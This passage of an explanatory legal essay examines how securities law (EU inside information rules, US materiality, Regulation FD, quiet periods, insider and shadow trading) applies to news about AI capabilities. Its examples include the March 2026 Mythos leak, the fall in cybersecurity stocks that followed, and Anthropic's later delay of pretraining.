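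The judges held that such an email could be precise enough, because a ban on selling shares implies bad news, but they left the final decision to the Swedish courts. They added that a company's own opinion about whether something is inside information is in principle irrelevant, and that even false information can qualify if it is credible. An email telling a listed AI company's supplier that a launch is on hold and that executives may not sell shares could therefore be inside information even if it doesn't mention hacking, and even if the company classifies its test results as a safety matter.

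The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Lafonta v Autorité des marchés financiers* (2015) that information can be inside information even if traders cannot tell from it which way the price will go. The hacking ability in the example could cost the company $50 billion or earn it $60 billion, but that uncertainty would not by itself exclude it from the definition.

European law differs from American law on unlikely disasters. Information about a future event counts as precise only if there is a realistic prospect that the event will happen, and in an earlier case, *Geltl* (2012), the European judges declined to relax this requirement for events with very large effects. Suppose our company sees a 1% chance that thieves will steal the model and that the consequences will wipe out $400 billion of the company's value, an expected loss of $4 billion. An American court could give weight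 to the size of the loss, while a European court might find no realistic prospect of theft and not consider the size. But the test result that revealed the hacking ability already exists, so it could still be inside information in Europe if investors could draw a conclusion about the share price from it.

In Europe, an issuer must publish inside information as soon as possible if it directly concerns the issuer. It may delay only if prompt publication would probably harm its legitimate interests, the delay is unlikely to mislead the public, and it can keep the information confidential. In the United States, a company does not have to publish a fact merely because it is material.

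### The Mythos leak of 26 March 2026

Anthropic failed to keep its information confidential in March. The software behind its website made every uploaded file public unless somebody marked it private, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*. Anyone who knew how to send the right request could read nearly 3,000 unpublished files without logging in.

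One of them was the draft post about Claude Mythos. In it, Anthropic wrote that it had finished training the model, that the model was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", and that organisations defending their software would get it early. The draft also described a new tier of models, larger and more expensive than Opus, the company's top tier until then. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) quoted a claim of "dramatically higher scores" on hacking and other tests, but no scores.

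It is hard to say whether a draft in an open store is "nonpublic". Suppose a trader had found the draft on the Wednesday. It was on the open internet, but investors in general did not know it was there, and share prices could hardly reflect it. An American court would therefore probably have treated it as nonpublic until Fortune published late on Thursday evening. Whether the trader could lawfully have used it is a separate question, which depends on how the trader got it and what duties came with it.

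Fortune's articles appeared after American exchanges had closed, so Friday 27 March was the first full trading day after the news. Nolan later reported that shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler, SentinelOne, Okta, Netskope and Tenable all fell between 5% and 11%. Other accounts give different figures, partly because reporters recorded them during trading. Hargreaves Lansdown's *US cybersecurity stocks slide as Anthropic accidentally leaks details* listed CrowdStrike down 5.4% and Tenable down 8.3% at 15:15 GMT, before noon in New York.

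The whole market fell that day because of the war with Iran. The S&P 500 lost 1.7% and the Nasdaq composite 2.1%, according to the Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday* (2026). The security companies fell roughly 3 to 9 percentage points more than the Nasdaq. If their shares normally move one and a half times as much as the index, the excess is nearer 2 to 8 points. That is still large for one day, and the war does not obviously explain why these companies did so much worse than the rest of the market. PYMNTS's *Concerns About AI Model Capabilities Drive Down Cybersecurity Stocks* relayed a Bloomberg report that also attributed the drop to the news about Mythos.

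Anthropic built Mythos, not any of these seven companies, but it was still private and had no public share price. The leak is therefore good evidence that news about the model was material to shareholders of other companies, but only indirect evidence of what it was worth to Anthropic's own. European law covers such cases, because inside information may relate to an issuer "indirectly". In the United States, they raise the question of shadow trading, which means using inside information about one company to trade the shares of another.

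The fall is poor evidence of how dangerous Mythos was, because investors were worried that capable AI models would compete with security products and reduce demand for them. *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports that analysts at the investment bank Stephens thought the market might be overreacting, because the danger in Mythos was misuse by attackers, and more attacks could increase the need for protection. If they were right, a more dangerous model should have pushed these shares up. Another bank, Berenberg, said the functions under discussion were "not new in principle".

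Cybersecurity shares fell again in April after Anthropic officially described what Mythos could do, as CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* reported. CrowdStrike lost 7% on 9 April, two days after Anthropic named it as a partner with access to the model. But by 21 May the sector had been rallying for six weeks, according to Webull, and one fund of cybersecurity shares had gained 17% since the start of the month.

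A court would judge whether the March news was material by what a reasonable investor would have made of it at the time, so it would not conclude from the rally that the news was immaterial. Investors can reasonably care about something that turns out not to matter. The European judges accept an actual price movement as evidence after the fact, but they don't require one.

### Dangerous, material, both or neither

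Mythos's hacking ability was dangerous because it could have caused large-scale harm, and material because investors in at least seven listed companies evidently wanted to know about it. But the two properties came from different consequences of the model, since a government would worry about attacks on hospitals and a fund manager about CrowdStrike's sales.

One of Mythos's discoveries was dangerous but almost certainly immaterial. The model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its strong security. An attacker who learned of it before the developers fixed it might have done serious damage. But volunteers develop OpenBSD, and it has no shares to trade. Mythos found thousands of flaws, and its ability to do so was material, but one repairable flaw would hardly have changed the total mix of information for investors in other companies.

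A harmless capability can still be material to investors. IBM's shares fell by more than 13% in February 2026 after Anthropic claimed that Claude could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old programming language that many banks still use on IBM's mainframes. An analyst quoted in Quinn's article on the fall, *Claude’s Security Plugin Sends Cyber Stocks Tumbling*, called the wider sell-off "narrative-led". An IBM shareholder who had known of the claim the day before could have avoided a large loss.

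The leaked files also included plans for a private retreat in England where Anthropic intended to let European chief executives try unreleased Claude capabilities. What they saw there could well have been material information, although the plans themselves were not dangerous and, on their own, were of little use to an investor.

### Should the law look at capabilities at all?

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes new AI reporting rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. Under the proposal, companies would focus on "material impacts – not abstract capabilities". A company would report, for example, that a model had failed widely, or that the company had lost access to a supplier's model it depended on. Legislators, courts and investors already understand effects on customers and financial results,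 whereas Strauss and colleagues consider technical thresholds for AI arbitrary.

Few investors know what a high score on a hacking test means for next year's revenue. A company that had to report every new ability would bury them in the kind of trivial information that the Supreme Court warned about in 1976.

The events of February 2026 also fit the argument. Fortune (2026) reported on 6 February that Anthropic's newest model could find unknown flaws in software, and that the company admitted attackers could use the same ability. On 23 February, after Anthropic had turned such an ability into a product for checking code, Quinn reported falling shares at CrowdStrike, Zscaler and SentinelOne. By then, the danger had been public for more than two weeks. Investors seem to have taken more notice once they could picture somebody buying the product.

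The Mythos leak is evidence to the contrary. When those shares fell in March, Anthropic had not announced a price or a release date, and it said the model was not ready for general release. Investors sold because of a claim about what the model could do. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that AI advances repeatedly set off falls in technology shares. If reasonable investors already trade on such claims, they can meet the TSC test even if a regulator considers them too abstract.

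This reply seems right as a reading of existing law. A capability matters to investors because it is early evidence of a business impact, and the Basic test exists to judge early evidence. A rule that no capability is material until it reaches customers or the accounts would resemble the fixed line that Basic's lawyers wanted, and it would not cover the weeks before a release, when insiders know most. Strauss and colleagues' approach makes more sense as advice on what companies should routinely publish than as a test of what their insiders may trade on. Companies do need some advice. In *Is the SEC Ready for the AI IPO Era?*, Jia finds signs in their filings that they are unsure when an AI event becomes material.

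The reply has a weakness too, because investors trade on claims before knowing whether they are true. A private AI company can wipe billions off other firms' market value with an exaggerated blog post, and the fall will look the same as one caused by a real breakthrough.

Neither approach would make securities law a good way to warn of danger, because shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, however much harm the company does to everyone else. Suppose our $500 billion company runs a 1-in-10,000 risk of an accident that would destroy it and cost the rest of the world $10 trillion. The expected cost is $1 billion for the rest of the world but only $50 million for shareholders, or 0.01% of their shares' value. An investor could reasonably ignore that risk, but a government would want to know about it.

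## Telling some investors before others

A listed company that learns something material about an unreleased model may want to tell its largest shareholders first. The main American rule on this is Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), which the SEC adopted in August 2000. A company that deliberately gives a fund manager material nonpublic information must normally give it to the whole market at the same time. The rule covers only fairness among investors, so it doesn't settle whether governments should be told before them.

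### Why the SEC adopted Regulation FD

In the late 1990s many companies warned favoured analysts and large institutions about coming earnings before they told everyone else. The SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000) compared this with insider trading, because a few people profited from access to insiders rather than from their own skill. But insider-trading law was poorly suited to stopping it, because courts generally required proof that the person passing on a tip had gained personally. That was hard to show when a finance chief briefed an analyst as part of the job.

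The SEC also worried that managers were using information to get favourable coverage. Companies sometimes left analysts who had criticised them off the next call, which gave analysts a reason to write positive reports. An AI company has a lot of information it could use this way, since nobody else can tell an investor how good its next model is.

Nearly 6,000 people and organisations commented on the proposal. Most were individual investors who supported it, and some were surprised that the practice was still legal. Critics from the securities industry said that executives could not judge on the spot what was material and would stop talking to outsiders altogether. The SEC adopted a softer version of the rule. Shareholders can't sue under it, and a company that misjudges whether a fact is material breaks the rule only if the mistake was reckless.

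### How the rule works

Regulation FD applies to companies with securities registered under the US Securities Exchange Act, which is required for listing on an American exchange, and to others that must file regular reports under the Act. It does not apply to private companies or to "foreign private issuers", a category that includes many foreign companies with shares listed in New York. A Chinese or European AI developer could therefore list there and remain exempt. Anthropic was not covered during its May 2026 funding round but became subject to the rule when it listed in November.

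The rule covers statements by directors, executives, investor-relations and press officers, and other staff who regularly talk to shareholders or market professionals. A safety researcher who secretly tips off a friend at a hedge fund is betraying the company, and insider-trading law applies instead. But an executive who tells the researcher to do it is responsible for the disclosure.

eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure*, the government's online text of the rule, covers disclosures to brokers, investment advisers, large institutional managers, investment funds and people associated with them. It also covers disclosures to any shareholder who could foreseeably trade on the information.

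Suppose Anthropic had been listed in April 2026, when it gave Mythos to the members of Project Glasswing. JPMorganChase would have been a covered recipient because it owns a brokerage. Amazon and Google would have been covered as shareholders if Anthropic could have foreseen that they would trade. A water company with no Anthropic shares would not have been covered, even if it learned the same things.

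The SEC's rule against selective disclosure exempts recipients who owe the company a duty of trust, such as its lawyers, accountants and investment bankers, and anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential. The second exception is broad enough to let a listed company brief chosen investors on an AI's hacking ability weeks before the public hears of it. The SEC accepted this because a recipient who then traded could be prosecuted for insider trading. But a fund manager who may not trade for three weeks can still use that time to decide what to buy on the day the news comes out.

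Companies can't avoid the rule by splitting a material fact into harmless-looking pieces. They may, however, give an analyst an immaterial detail, even if it happens to complete what the analyst has worked out independently. An executive could probably mention that the company had hired a few more safeguards engineers, but could not reveal a delayed launch through hints spread over three phone calls.

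### Deadlines after a selective disclosure

The deadline for publishing depends on what the speaker knew. Suppose the finance chief of our $500 billion company tells several fund managers at dinner on Friday evening that the company may have to hold its model back for six months. If the finance chief knew the information was material and nonpublic, or was reckless in not knowing, the disclosure was intentional and the company should have published at the same moment, so publishing on Monday would be too late.

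If the finance chief instead answered an unexpected question without realising that the answer was material, the disclosure was unintentional. The company must then publish the information "promptly" once a senior official learns of the remark and knows, or is reckless in not knowing, that it was material and nonpublic. The deadline is 24 hours later or the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later. If the company's chief lawyer learns of the remark and realises it was material and nonpublic at 9 p.m. on a Friday, the company has until trading opens on Monday morning. If the lawyer realises this at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday, the company has until 10 a.m. on Wednesday.

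The company may also be able to correct the mistake without a public announcement. The SEC accepts a confidentiality agreement made after the disclosure, provided the recipient has not yet traded on the information or shared it. So the finance chief could call everyone who was at the dinner and ask them to agree to keep the information confidential.

A company can publish by submitting a Form 8-K, which reports events between regular financial reports, or by using another method that reaches the public broadly. In 2000 the other methods were mostly press releases and open conference calls. The SEC accepted social media in a 2013 report, provided investors know in advance which channels to watch. That report was about Netflix, whose chief executive had posted viewing figures on a personal Facebook page.

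Penalties under Regulation FD have been modest. AT&T agreed in 2022 to pay $6.25 million, then a record, over calls in which its staff had given sales information to analysts at about 20 firms. That is about 0.001% of the value of our $500 billion company.

### What changed for analysts and investors

Regulation FD seems to have reduced the advantage analysts gained from connections to company executives. *Sell-Side School Ties* (Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, 2010) compared the universities attended by analysts and senior company officers. Before the rule, stocks recommended by analysts who had attended the same university as a senior officer of the company beat those recommended by other analysts by 9.36% a year. Afterwards the difference was close to zero. In Britain, which did not change its rules at that time, the difference stayed large.

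*The Effectiveness of Regulation FD* (Gintschel and Markov, 2004) found that share prices moved 28% less when analysts published forecasts and recommendations after the rule took effect, as one would expect if analysts had less private information to pass on. But the technology bubble was bursting at the same time, and American exchanges were switching from pricing shares in fractions to cents. A simple before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the rule's effect from the effects of these other changes, so the British comparison is more persuasive.

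The critics' fear that companies would go silent was mostly wrong. Heflin, Subramanyam and Zhang (2003), in *Regulation FD and the Financial Information Environment*, found that companies published substantially more forward-looking statements about earnings. Share prices before an earnings announcement were also closer to the prices after it, so the announcements surprised investors less. Bailey, Li, Mao and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation Fair Disclosure and Earnings Information*, found that the extra disclosure covered only the current quarter and that analysts disagreed more about later ones. Information about the current quarter is less useful than information about later ones for valuing an unreleased AI model, which might earn nothing for a year.

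The improvement may have hurt small companies. Gomes, Gorton and Madureira (2007), in *SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, Information, and the Cost of Capital*, found that small firms lost 17% of the analysts following them on average, while large firms gained 7%. Small firms also had to offer investors higher returns. The leading AI companies are unlikely to have trouble attracting analysts, so this harm matters less for them.

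Private meetings between managers and investors are still legal, and they still seem to help investors. *What Are We Meeting For?* (Solomon and Soltes, 2015) uses one New York-listed company's records of every one-on-one meeting between its senior managers and investors. Investors made better-informed trades after meeting the managers, and hedge funds accounted for most of the improvement. The study covers only one company, and investors may have asked for meetings when they were already studying it closely.

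*Corporate Jets and Private Meetings with Investors* (Bushee, Gerakos and Lee, 2018) tracked corporate jets to look for such meetings across many companies. It found unusual share-price movements around trips to cities with many large investors, and changes in local institutions' holdings in the company. Managers may have broken the rule at some of these meetings, but investors could have learned something even if they didn't. For example, a fund manager who asks when the next model is coming can learn something from a long pause.

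### Regulators, journalists and the public

The SEC first proposed a rule covering disclosures to anyone outside the company. Commenters objected that this would interfere with ordinary conversations with customers, suppliers, strategic partners and government regulators. The SEC agreed and limited the rule to disclosures to people likely to trade or to advise others on trading. It said it did not want the rule to cover communications with government agencies and the media.

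Securities law allows a listed AI company to give CAISI the full results of its hacking tests in March and tell the market nothing until June. This weakens any company's claim that its duties to shareholders are a reason to delay telling officials. But the law doesn't require the company to tell the government, and it also allows the company to brief ten funds under confidentiality agreements instead.

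Regulation FD could make things worse in one situation. If our finance chief lets slip at dinner that the model can break into well-defended networks, and one of the guests refuses to promise silence, the company may have to tell the whole market by Monday morning. The rule has no exception for public safety, so criminals could learn of the ability before the agencies that protect power stations do. The company could reduce the harm by telling those agencies over the weekend and by publishing the likely delay without the technical details of the attack, which it would not have to disclose.

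### Briefing investors before a listing

A private company has much more freedom and may tell one investor more than another. It can sell shares to a few wealthy or institutional buyers without registering the sale with the SEC, and it usually has them sign confidentiality agreements before it opens its records. Fraud law forbids it to lie or to omit facts without which its statements would be misleading, but it doesn't have to tell the public what it told the buyers. Anthropic could lawfully have given its lead investors the hacking results for its next model during the May round, though nobody has shown that it did.

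A company preparing to list can also "test the waters" by privately asking institutions whether they would buy its shares. Congress gave this right to smaller companies in 2012, and the SEC extended it to all companies in 2019 through Rule 163B. The company may talk to institutions that invest at least $100 million in securities and to certain smaller ones, typically those with more than $5 million in assets. These talks can happen before or after it files its registration statement, the document that describes the company and the shares on offer. The company does not have to file its presentation with the SEC or show it to the public, although SEC staff may ask for a copy. It must not mislead the institutions or contradict the registration statement.

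The public hears much less during these months, which lawyers call the quiet period. Before a company files, American law forbids it to offer the shares to the public, and "offer" includes publicity that might create interest in them. After filing, it must make written offers mainly through its prospectus. In 2004 *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company listed, and Google added the whole interview to its prospectus.

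The law allows a company to publish a brief notice that it plans an offering. StorageNewsletter's *Anthropic Confidentially Submits Draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) reprints the one Anthropic issued in June. In it, Anthropic disclosed that it had submitted a draft registration statement and might go public, but had not yet set a price or the number of shares. Anthropic filed the public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. In the more than four months between, a large pension fund could lawfully have asked Anthropic in private about its next model, while a nurse with some savings had the notice and whatever Anthropic told its customers. SEC staff letters about the offering might reveal whether Anthropic held such talks with large investors, known as "testing the waters". But the SEC waits at least 20 business days after a registration takes effect to publish these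 letters, so they could not appear before mid-December.

The quiet period is a poor excuse for hiding a danger, however, because a company may keep publishing the kind of factual information it normally gives its customers. Anthropic's *Announcements* page lists the release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, one day before the company began its roadshow, the presentations at which it pitched its shares to investors. Lawyers have some reason to be nervous about warnings, because a claim that a model can break into almost anything may also attract buyers for the shares. To address that concern, they could keep the warning factual, leave out any mention of the offering and put any material facts in the prospectus. These rules also don't stop a company from telling a security agency about the danger.

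Once a company is listed, Regulation FD also applies to new share sales. It exempts most spoken presentations made after the company files for a registered offering, but not meetings held before filing to gauge institutions' interest. To share anything material in those meetings, the company needs the institutions to agree to keep it confidential.

### Anthropic's delay of 30 November 2026

Eleven days after Anthropic was listed, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies should slow development enough to manage its risks, proposed principles for a federal law and described steps Anthropic was already taking.

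News reports disagreed about what was delayed. Johnson reported a six-week delay to a model's public release, while *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described a delay to both training and release. The essay itself describes three separate delays.

| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better protection against theft of the model, and better alignment |
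| General release of new frontier models | Until its safeguards improve | The classifiers that detect misuse were not good enough |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Not specified | More testing, monitoring and controls |

The six weeks therefore apply to training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage, in which Amodei added that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. The pause on general releases is a separate decision about models that already existed, and it had delayed some launches by then. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports the two separately.

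An investor would care about the difference between the training delay and the pause on general releases. A model whose pretraining starts in January still has to go through reinforcement learning and testing, so a six-week delay affects sales much later in the year. Anthropic also already had the unreleased models on Kaplan's chart. The pause on general releases could reduce revenue sooner, and Amodei gave no end date for it, yet it got less attention. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the training delay set Anthropic back much, since the company might have just finished pretraining other models and could use its computers for their later stages.

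The shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan. They closed up $14.57, or 15.9%, at $106.45, according to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). An investor who bought $10 million of shares at Friday's closing price of $91.88 would have gained about $1.6 million by Monday's close.

The delay may not explain the whole rise. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the day's trading, reports that the Nasdaq composite gained 1.45% and Alphabet 7.4%. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, which may have drawn bargain hunters. There were also rumours that the company had made a discovery in cryptography. Some investors may have seen the delay as a sign of trustworthiness, but a trader told about it on Friday could just as easily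 have expected the price to fall and sold.

Regulation FD requires a company to publish information only if it has told a covered recipient. If Anthropic told no investors about the delay beforehand, or told only investors who had promised confidentiality, it could have kept quiet without breaking the rule. It also didn't necessarily have to file a Form 8-K, because a postponed training run is not on the form's list of events that companies must report. The reports by AP, Nolan, Johnson and Constantin do not mention an 8-K, so it is unclear whether Anthropic filed one.

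The essay appeared on Amodei's personal website. If Anthropic had needed to satisfy Regulation FD, posting it there might not have been enough on its own, unless the company had told investors to check the site. Press coverage would have helped. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) appears to have gone online at 9:07 a.m. in New York, 23 minutes before trading began, although the page's data also contain a later time of 10:04. Anthropic could have given reporters the essay a day early, because the rule doesn't cover the media.

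Some outsiders could have known about the delay earlier. METR, SecureBio and Accenture had evaluators inside Anthropic with "employee-like access", according to Johnson. Amazon and Google, which supply computing power, might have noticed that a large training run had not started in November. If they inferred this from activity in their own data centres, Anthropic would have disclosed nothing and Regulation FD would not apply. Amodei wrote only that the company had "recently decided" on the delay, so it is unclear whether the decision came before or after the public bought shares on 19 November.

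A harder case may arise in early January, because Amodei said the delay could grow longer if progress on safety was unsatisfactory. Suppose a fund manager then asks Anthropic's finance chief whether training is still on schedule. SEC staff advise that confirming an old forecast in private can convey new information, depending partly on how much time has passed. A "yes" might therefore be material, even though it seems only to repeat what is public, because the schedule could have changed in the previous six weeks.

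### Prompt publication in Europe

European law requires issuers to publish inside information promptly, even if they have told no outsider. The rule covers companies that have sought or approved trading in their securities on a European venue, so Anthropic is not subject to it merely because it is listed on Nasdaq. A European company in the same position would have had to publish a material decision to delay training soon after making it, unless it had grounds for waiting.

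Those grounds changed on 5 June 2026, when the last parts of a reform known as the Listing Act took effect. A company still needs a legitimate interest in waiting and must keep the information confidential. But the old condition about not misleading the public has been replaced by a requirement that the information not contrast with the company's latest public announcement or other communication on the same matter. For example, a company that has announced a spring launch can't delay disclosing a decision to cancel it, though it would have more freedom to delay if it had never mentioned a date.

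The reform also removed the duty to publish intermediate steps in a drawn-out process. A company negotiating a merger, for example, now has to announce only the final event. The same reasoning could apply to an AI company whose board spends a month deciding whether to hold back a model. It is less clear whether a test result showing that the model can hack is a step toward that decision or news in its own right. If companies can treat it as a step, the European public may hear of dangerous capabilities later than under the old rule. The law still prohibits insiders from trading on what they learn during the process.

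Europe's rule on selective disclosure is also broader than the American one, Regulation FD. An issuer that gives inside information to anyone in the course of business must publish it at the same time, or promptly if the disclosure was unintentional, unless the recipient has a duty of confidentiality. The European rule would therefore cover telling a water company, while Regulation FD would apply only if the company was likely to trade the issuer's shares. Officials usually have a legal duty to keep such information secret, so an issuer can tell them first in Europe too.

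Companies that want to gauge interest in a share sale can use a procedure called a market sounding. Before revealing inside information, the company asks each investor to agree to receive it and warns them not to trade on it or pass it on. The company keeps records for five years and tells the investors when the information is no longer inside information. The full procedure has been optional for companies since December 2024, but following it protects them against a charge of unlawful disclosure. Like Rule 163B, it lets large investors lawfully receive information early, but it leaves a clearer record of who learned what and when.

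The Market Abuse Regulation lets companies delay publishing news specifically to protect people other than shareholders, but only in finance. A bank may delay news that could endanger the financial system if its regulator agrees that waiting is in the public interest. The regulation has no similar provision for an AI company with news that could help attackers. To give hospitals time to repair their software before publication, the company would have to argue that the delay serves its own legitimate interests.

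## Who may trade on knowledge of a capability

An AI company can lawfully tell chosen investors, partners and officials about an unreleased model weeks before the public hears of it. Whether they may then trade on that knowledge depends mostly on what they have promised and to whom. American law generally lets people trade with better information than everyone else, unless doing so deceives someone they owe a duty to. One person may therefore be allowed to trade on a fact about a model while another who knows the same fact is not.

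### From equal access to duties

In November 1963 the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur drilled a hole near Timmins, Ontario, and found very rich copper and zinc ore. It kept the find secret while it bought the surrounding land, and some of its executives and staff bought shares, as well as options that would pay off if the price rose. The shares rose from about $18 that month to $58 the following May, after the company had announced the find. In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968), the federal appeals court in New York held that anyone with material inside information must either disclose it to the public or abstain from trading. The judges wanted investors to have "relatively equal access to material information".

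The court accepted that the company had a good reason for secrecy, but its staff still could not trade while the secret lasted. The staff of a listed AI company that keeps its model's hacking ability secret from criminals are in the same position.

In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a duty to disclose does not arise from "the mere possession of nonpublic market information". Vincent Chiarella worked for a New York printer that prepared takeover documents. The drafts omitted the companies' names, but he worked out which firms were about to receive bids, bought their shares and made about $30,000. A jury convicted him, but the Court threw out the conviction because he had no relationship with the people who sold him the shares and so had no duty to tell them anything.

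Three years later the Court considered what happens when an insider passes information on. Ronald Secrist, a former officer of the insurance group Equity Funding, told the stock analyst Raymond Dirks that the company had hugely overstated its assets. Secrist wanted someone to expose the fraud because regulators had not acted on similar complaints from employees. Dirks investigated and urged *The Wall Street Journal* to publish the story, but it declined at first. He also told clients and other investors, some of whom sold a total of more than $16 million of shares before the public knew.

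The SEC censured Dirks, but the Supreme Court cleared him in *Dirks v. SEC* (1983). Someone who receives a tip is liable only if the insider breached a duty by giving it and the recipient knew or should have known of the breach. The insider must also have expected a personal benefit, such as money or the satisfaction of making a gift to a friend who trades. Secrist, who tipped Dirks, was not seeking any such benefit.

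Suppose a researcher at our $500 billion company believes that its managers are hiding the model's hacking ability, and warns a fund manager in the hope that the story will come out. Under Dirks, if the researcher gains nothing from the warning, the fund could probably sell its shares in the company before the warning reached any government or newspaper.

In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court extended the law to people who deceive the source of their information. James O'Hagan was a partner in a Minneapolis law firm whose client was secretly planning to buy the food company Pillsbury. He bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million. Like Chiarella, he had no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, but the Court held that he had committed fraud through misappropriation, by secretly using information that his firm and its client had trusted him with.

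The offence requires deception, so the justices accepted that a trader who tells the source of the information about the planned trade beforehand does not commit this kind of fraud, although other laws may still apply. An AI company could therefore weaken the case against an investor by agreeing in advance that the investor may trade other companies' shares.

### Shares in private companies

All four judgments interpret section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act and the SEC's Rule 10b-5. The Act covers the purchase or sale of "any security", a phrase the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in Chiarella, so it applies to shares in private companies too. In 2011, for example, the SEC sued Stiefel Laboratories, a family-run maker of skin medicines, alleging that it had bought back shares from employees at low prices without telling them that outside investors valued the company much more highly.

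In a private sale, whether an investor deceives anyone can depend on who is selling. An investor who learns the hacking results from Anthropic during a funding round and buys new shares from the company deceives nobody, because Anthropic knows at least as much as the investor. But buying shares from a former employee who has not heard the results could be misappropriation if Anthropic shared the results only so that the investor could assess the funding round.

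Prosecutors can also charge securities fraud under section 1348 of the federal criminal code, but only for companies that have registered securities or must file regular reports. They could have used the statute for trades in CrowdStrike's shares, but not for trades in Anthropic's while Anthropic was private.

### Shadow trading and the Panuwat appeal

Since Anthropic was private until November 2026, most people who wanted to profit from early knowledge of Mythos would have had to trade other companies' shares, a practice known as shadow trading. The main case on shadow trading is that of Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation. In August 2016 he learned that Pfizer was keen to buy Medivation, and within minutes he bought options on Incyte, another drug company that had no part in the deal. Incyte's shares rose about 8% when Medivation announced its sale, probably because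 investors thought Incyte might be the next to receive a bid. Panuwat made about $107,000.

A jury found Panuwat liable in 2024, and the judge fined him three times his profit, according to Baker and Erroll (2024), in *Shadow Trading Conviction Draws Maximum Penalty*. The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading* explains that the trial court saw Medivation and Incyte as part of the same niche of the industry, so news about one could be material to the other. The court also reasoned that Panuwat breached his duty to Medivation by using its secret for himself.

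Panuwat appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based. Akin's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) describes the hearing on 11 June. Much of it concerned Medivation's insider-trading policy, which barred employees from using the company's secrets to trade in "another publicly traded company", including its significant collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers and competitors. Panuwat argued that this list was complete and did not include Incyte. The trial judge had read the list as examples. One appeals judge called the SEC's reading a "stretch", while another thought the people who wrote the policy "knew what they were doing".

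The judges also asked whether Panuwat would have had a duty without the policy, simply because Medivation had entrusted him with the information, and whether a written policy overrides such a duty. Akin expects that the most Panuwat can win is a new trial. No ruling was known as of early December 2026. If the court upholds the verdict, it will be the first federal appeals court to accept shadow trading as an offence.

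The wording of the policy could decide a similar case about AI. Suppose an Anthropic employee under a policy like Medivation's had shorted CrowdStrike's shares, betting that they would fall, before the Mythos leak. If CrowdStrike had already agreed to join Project Glasswing, it would have counted as a partner, even if the policy covered only the kinds of company it listed. A bet against Okta, which sells login software, might have been covered only if Okta was a competitor, customer or supplier. Yet Okta's shares fell on the same day for much the same reason.

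### An investor under a confidentiality agreement

Suppose a venture investor in Anthropic, who has promised to keep the company's information confidential, hears about Mythos in early March 2026 and shorts $10 million of cybersecurity shares. When the news leaks, the shares fall 5% to 11%, and the investor gains $500,000 to $1.1 million.

Under the SEC's Rule 10b5-2, agreeing to keep information confidential is enough to create the duty required for misappropriation. A court questioned this in the case of Mark Cuban, who owned about 6% of the search company Mamma.com. In 2004 the company's chief executive told him in confidence about a planned share sale, and Cuban sold his stake before the announcement, avoiding a loss of about $750,000. A Texas judge dismissed the SEC's case in 2009, reasoning that someone who agrees to keep information secret has not necessarily agreed to refrain from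 trading on it. An appeals court revived the case without settling that point, and a jury cleared Cuban in 2013.

If the investor's contract allows it to use Anthropic's information only to evaluate or monitor the investment, shorting CrowdStrike probably breaches the contract. If the contract only forbids disclosure, the investor can argue, as Cuban did, that it never agreed not to trade. Venture funds also often insist on remaining free to invest in competing companies, and a fund might argue that Anthropic accepted such trades by agreeing to that term. The SEC would have to rebut that argument and also persuade a court that shadow trading is illegal.

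The financial penalties might not deter the investor either. In a civil case the SEC can usually recover the profit and seek a penalty of up to three times as much. Let *G* be the gain and *p* the chance of being caught. The expected profit is then:

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × 3*G* = *G* × (1 − 4*p*)

This is positive whenever *p* is below 25%. The calculation leaves out prison, legal costs and a ruined reputation, which many investors would fear more than the fine.

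### A partner company's employee

An engineer at CrowdStrike who learned in March that the company would join Glasswing could not lawfully trade CrowdStrike's shares if the news was material. As in Texas Gulf Sulphur, employees owe a duty to their own company's shareholders, and that duty applies here even though the news came from Anthropic.

If the engineer instead bet against a rival such as Zscaler, the case would look more like O'Hagan's. Anthropic trusted CrowdStrike with the information and CrowdStrike trusted the engineer, much as O'Hagan's client had trusted his firm. The engineer doesn't need to have signed anything with Anthropic, since secretly misusing the employer's information is enough. It is again unclear whether CrowdStrike's policy covers trading in Zscaler, and whether the engineer has a duty if it doesn't.

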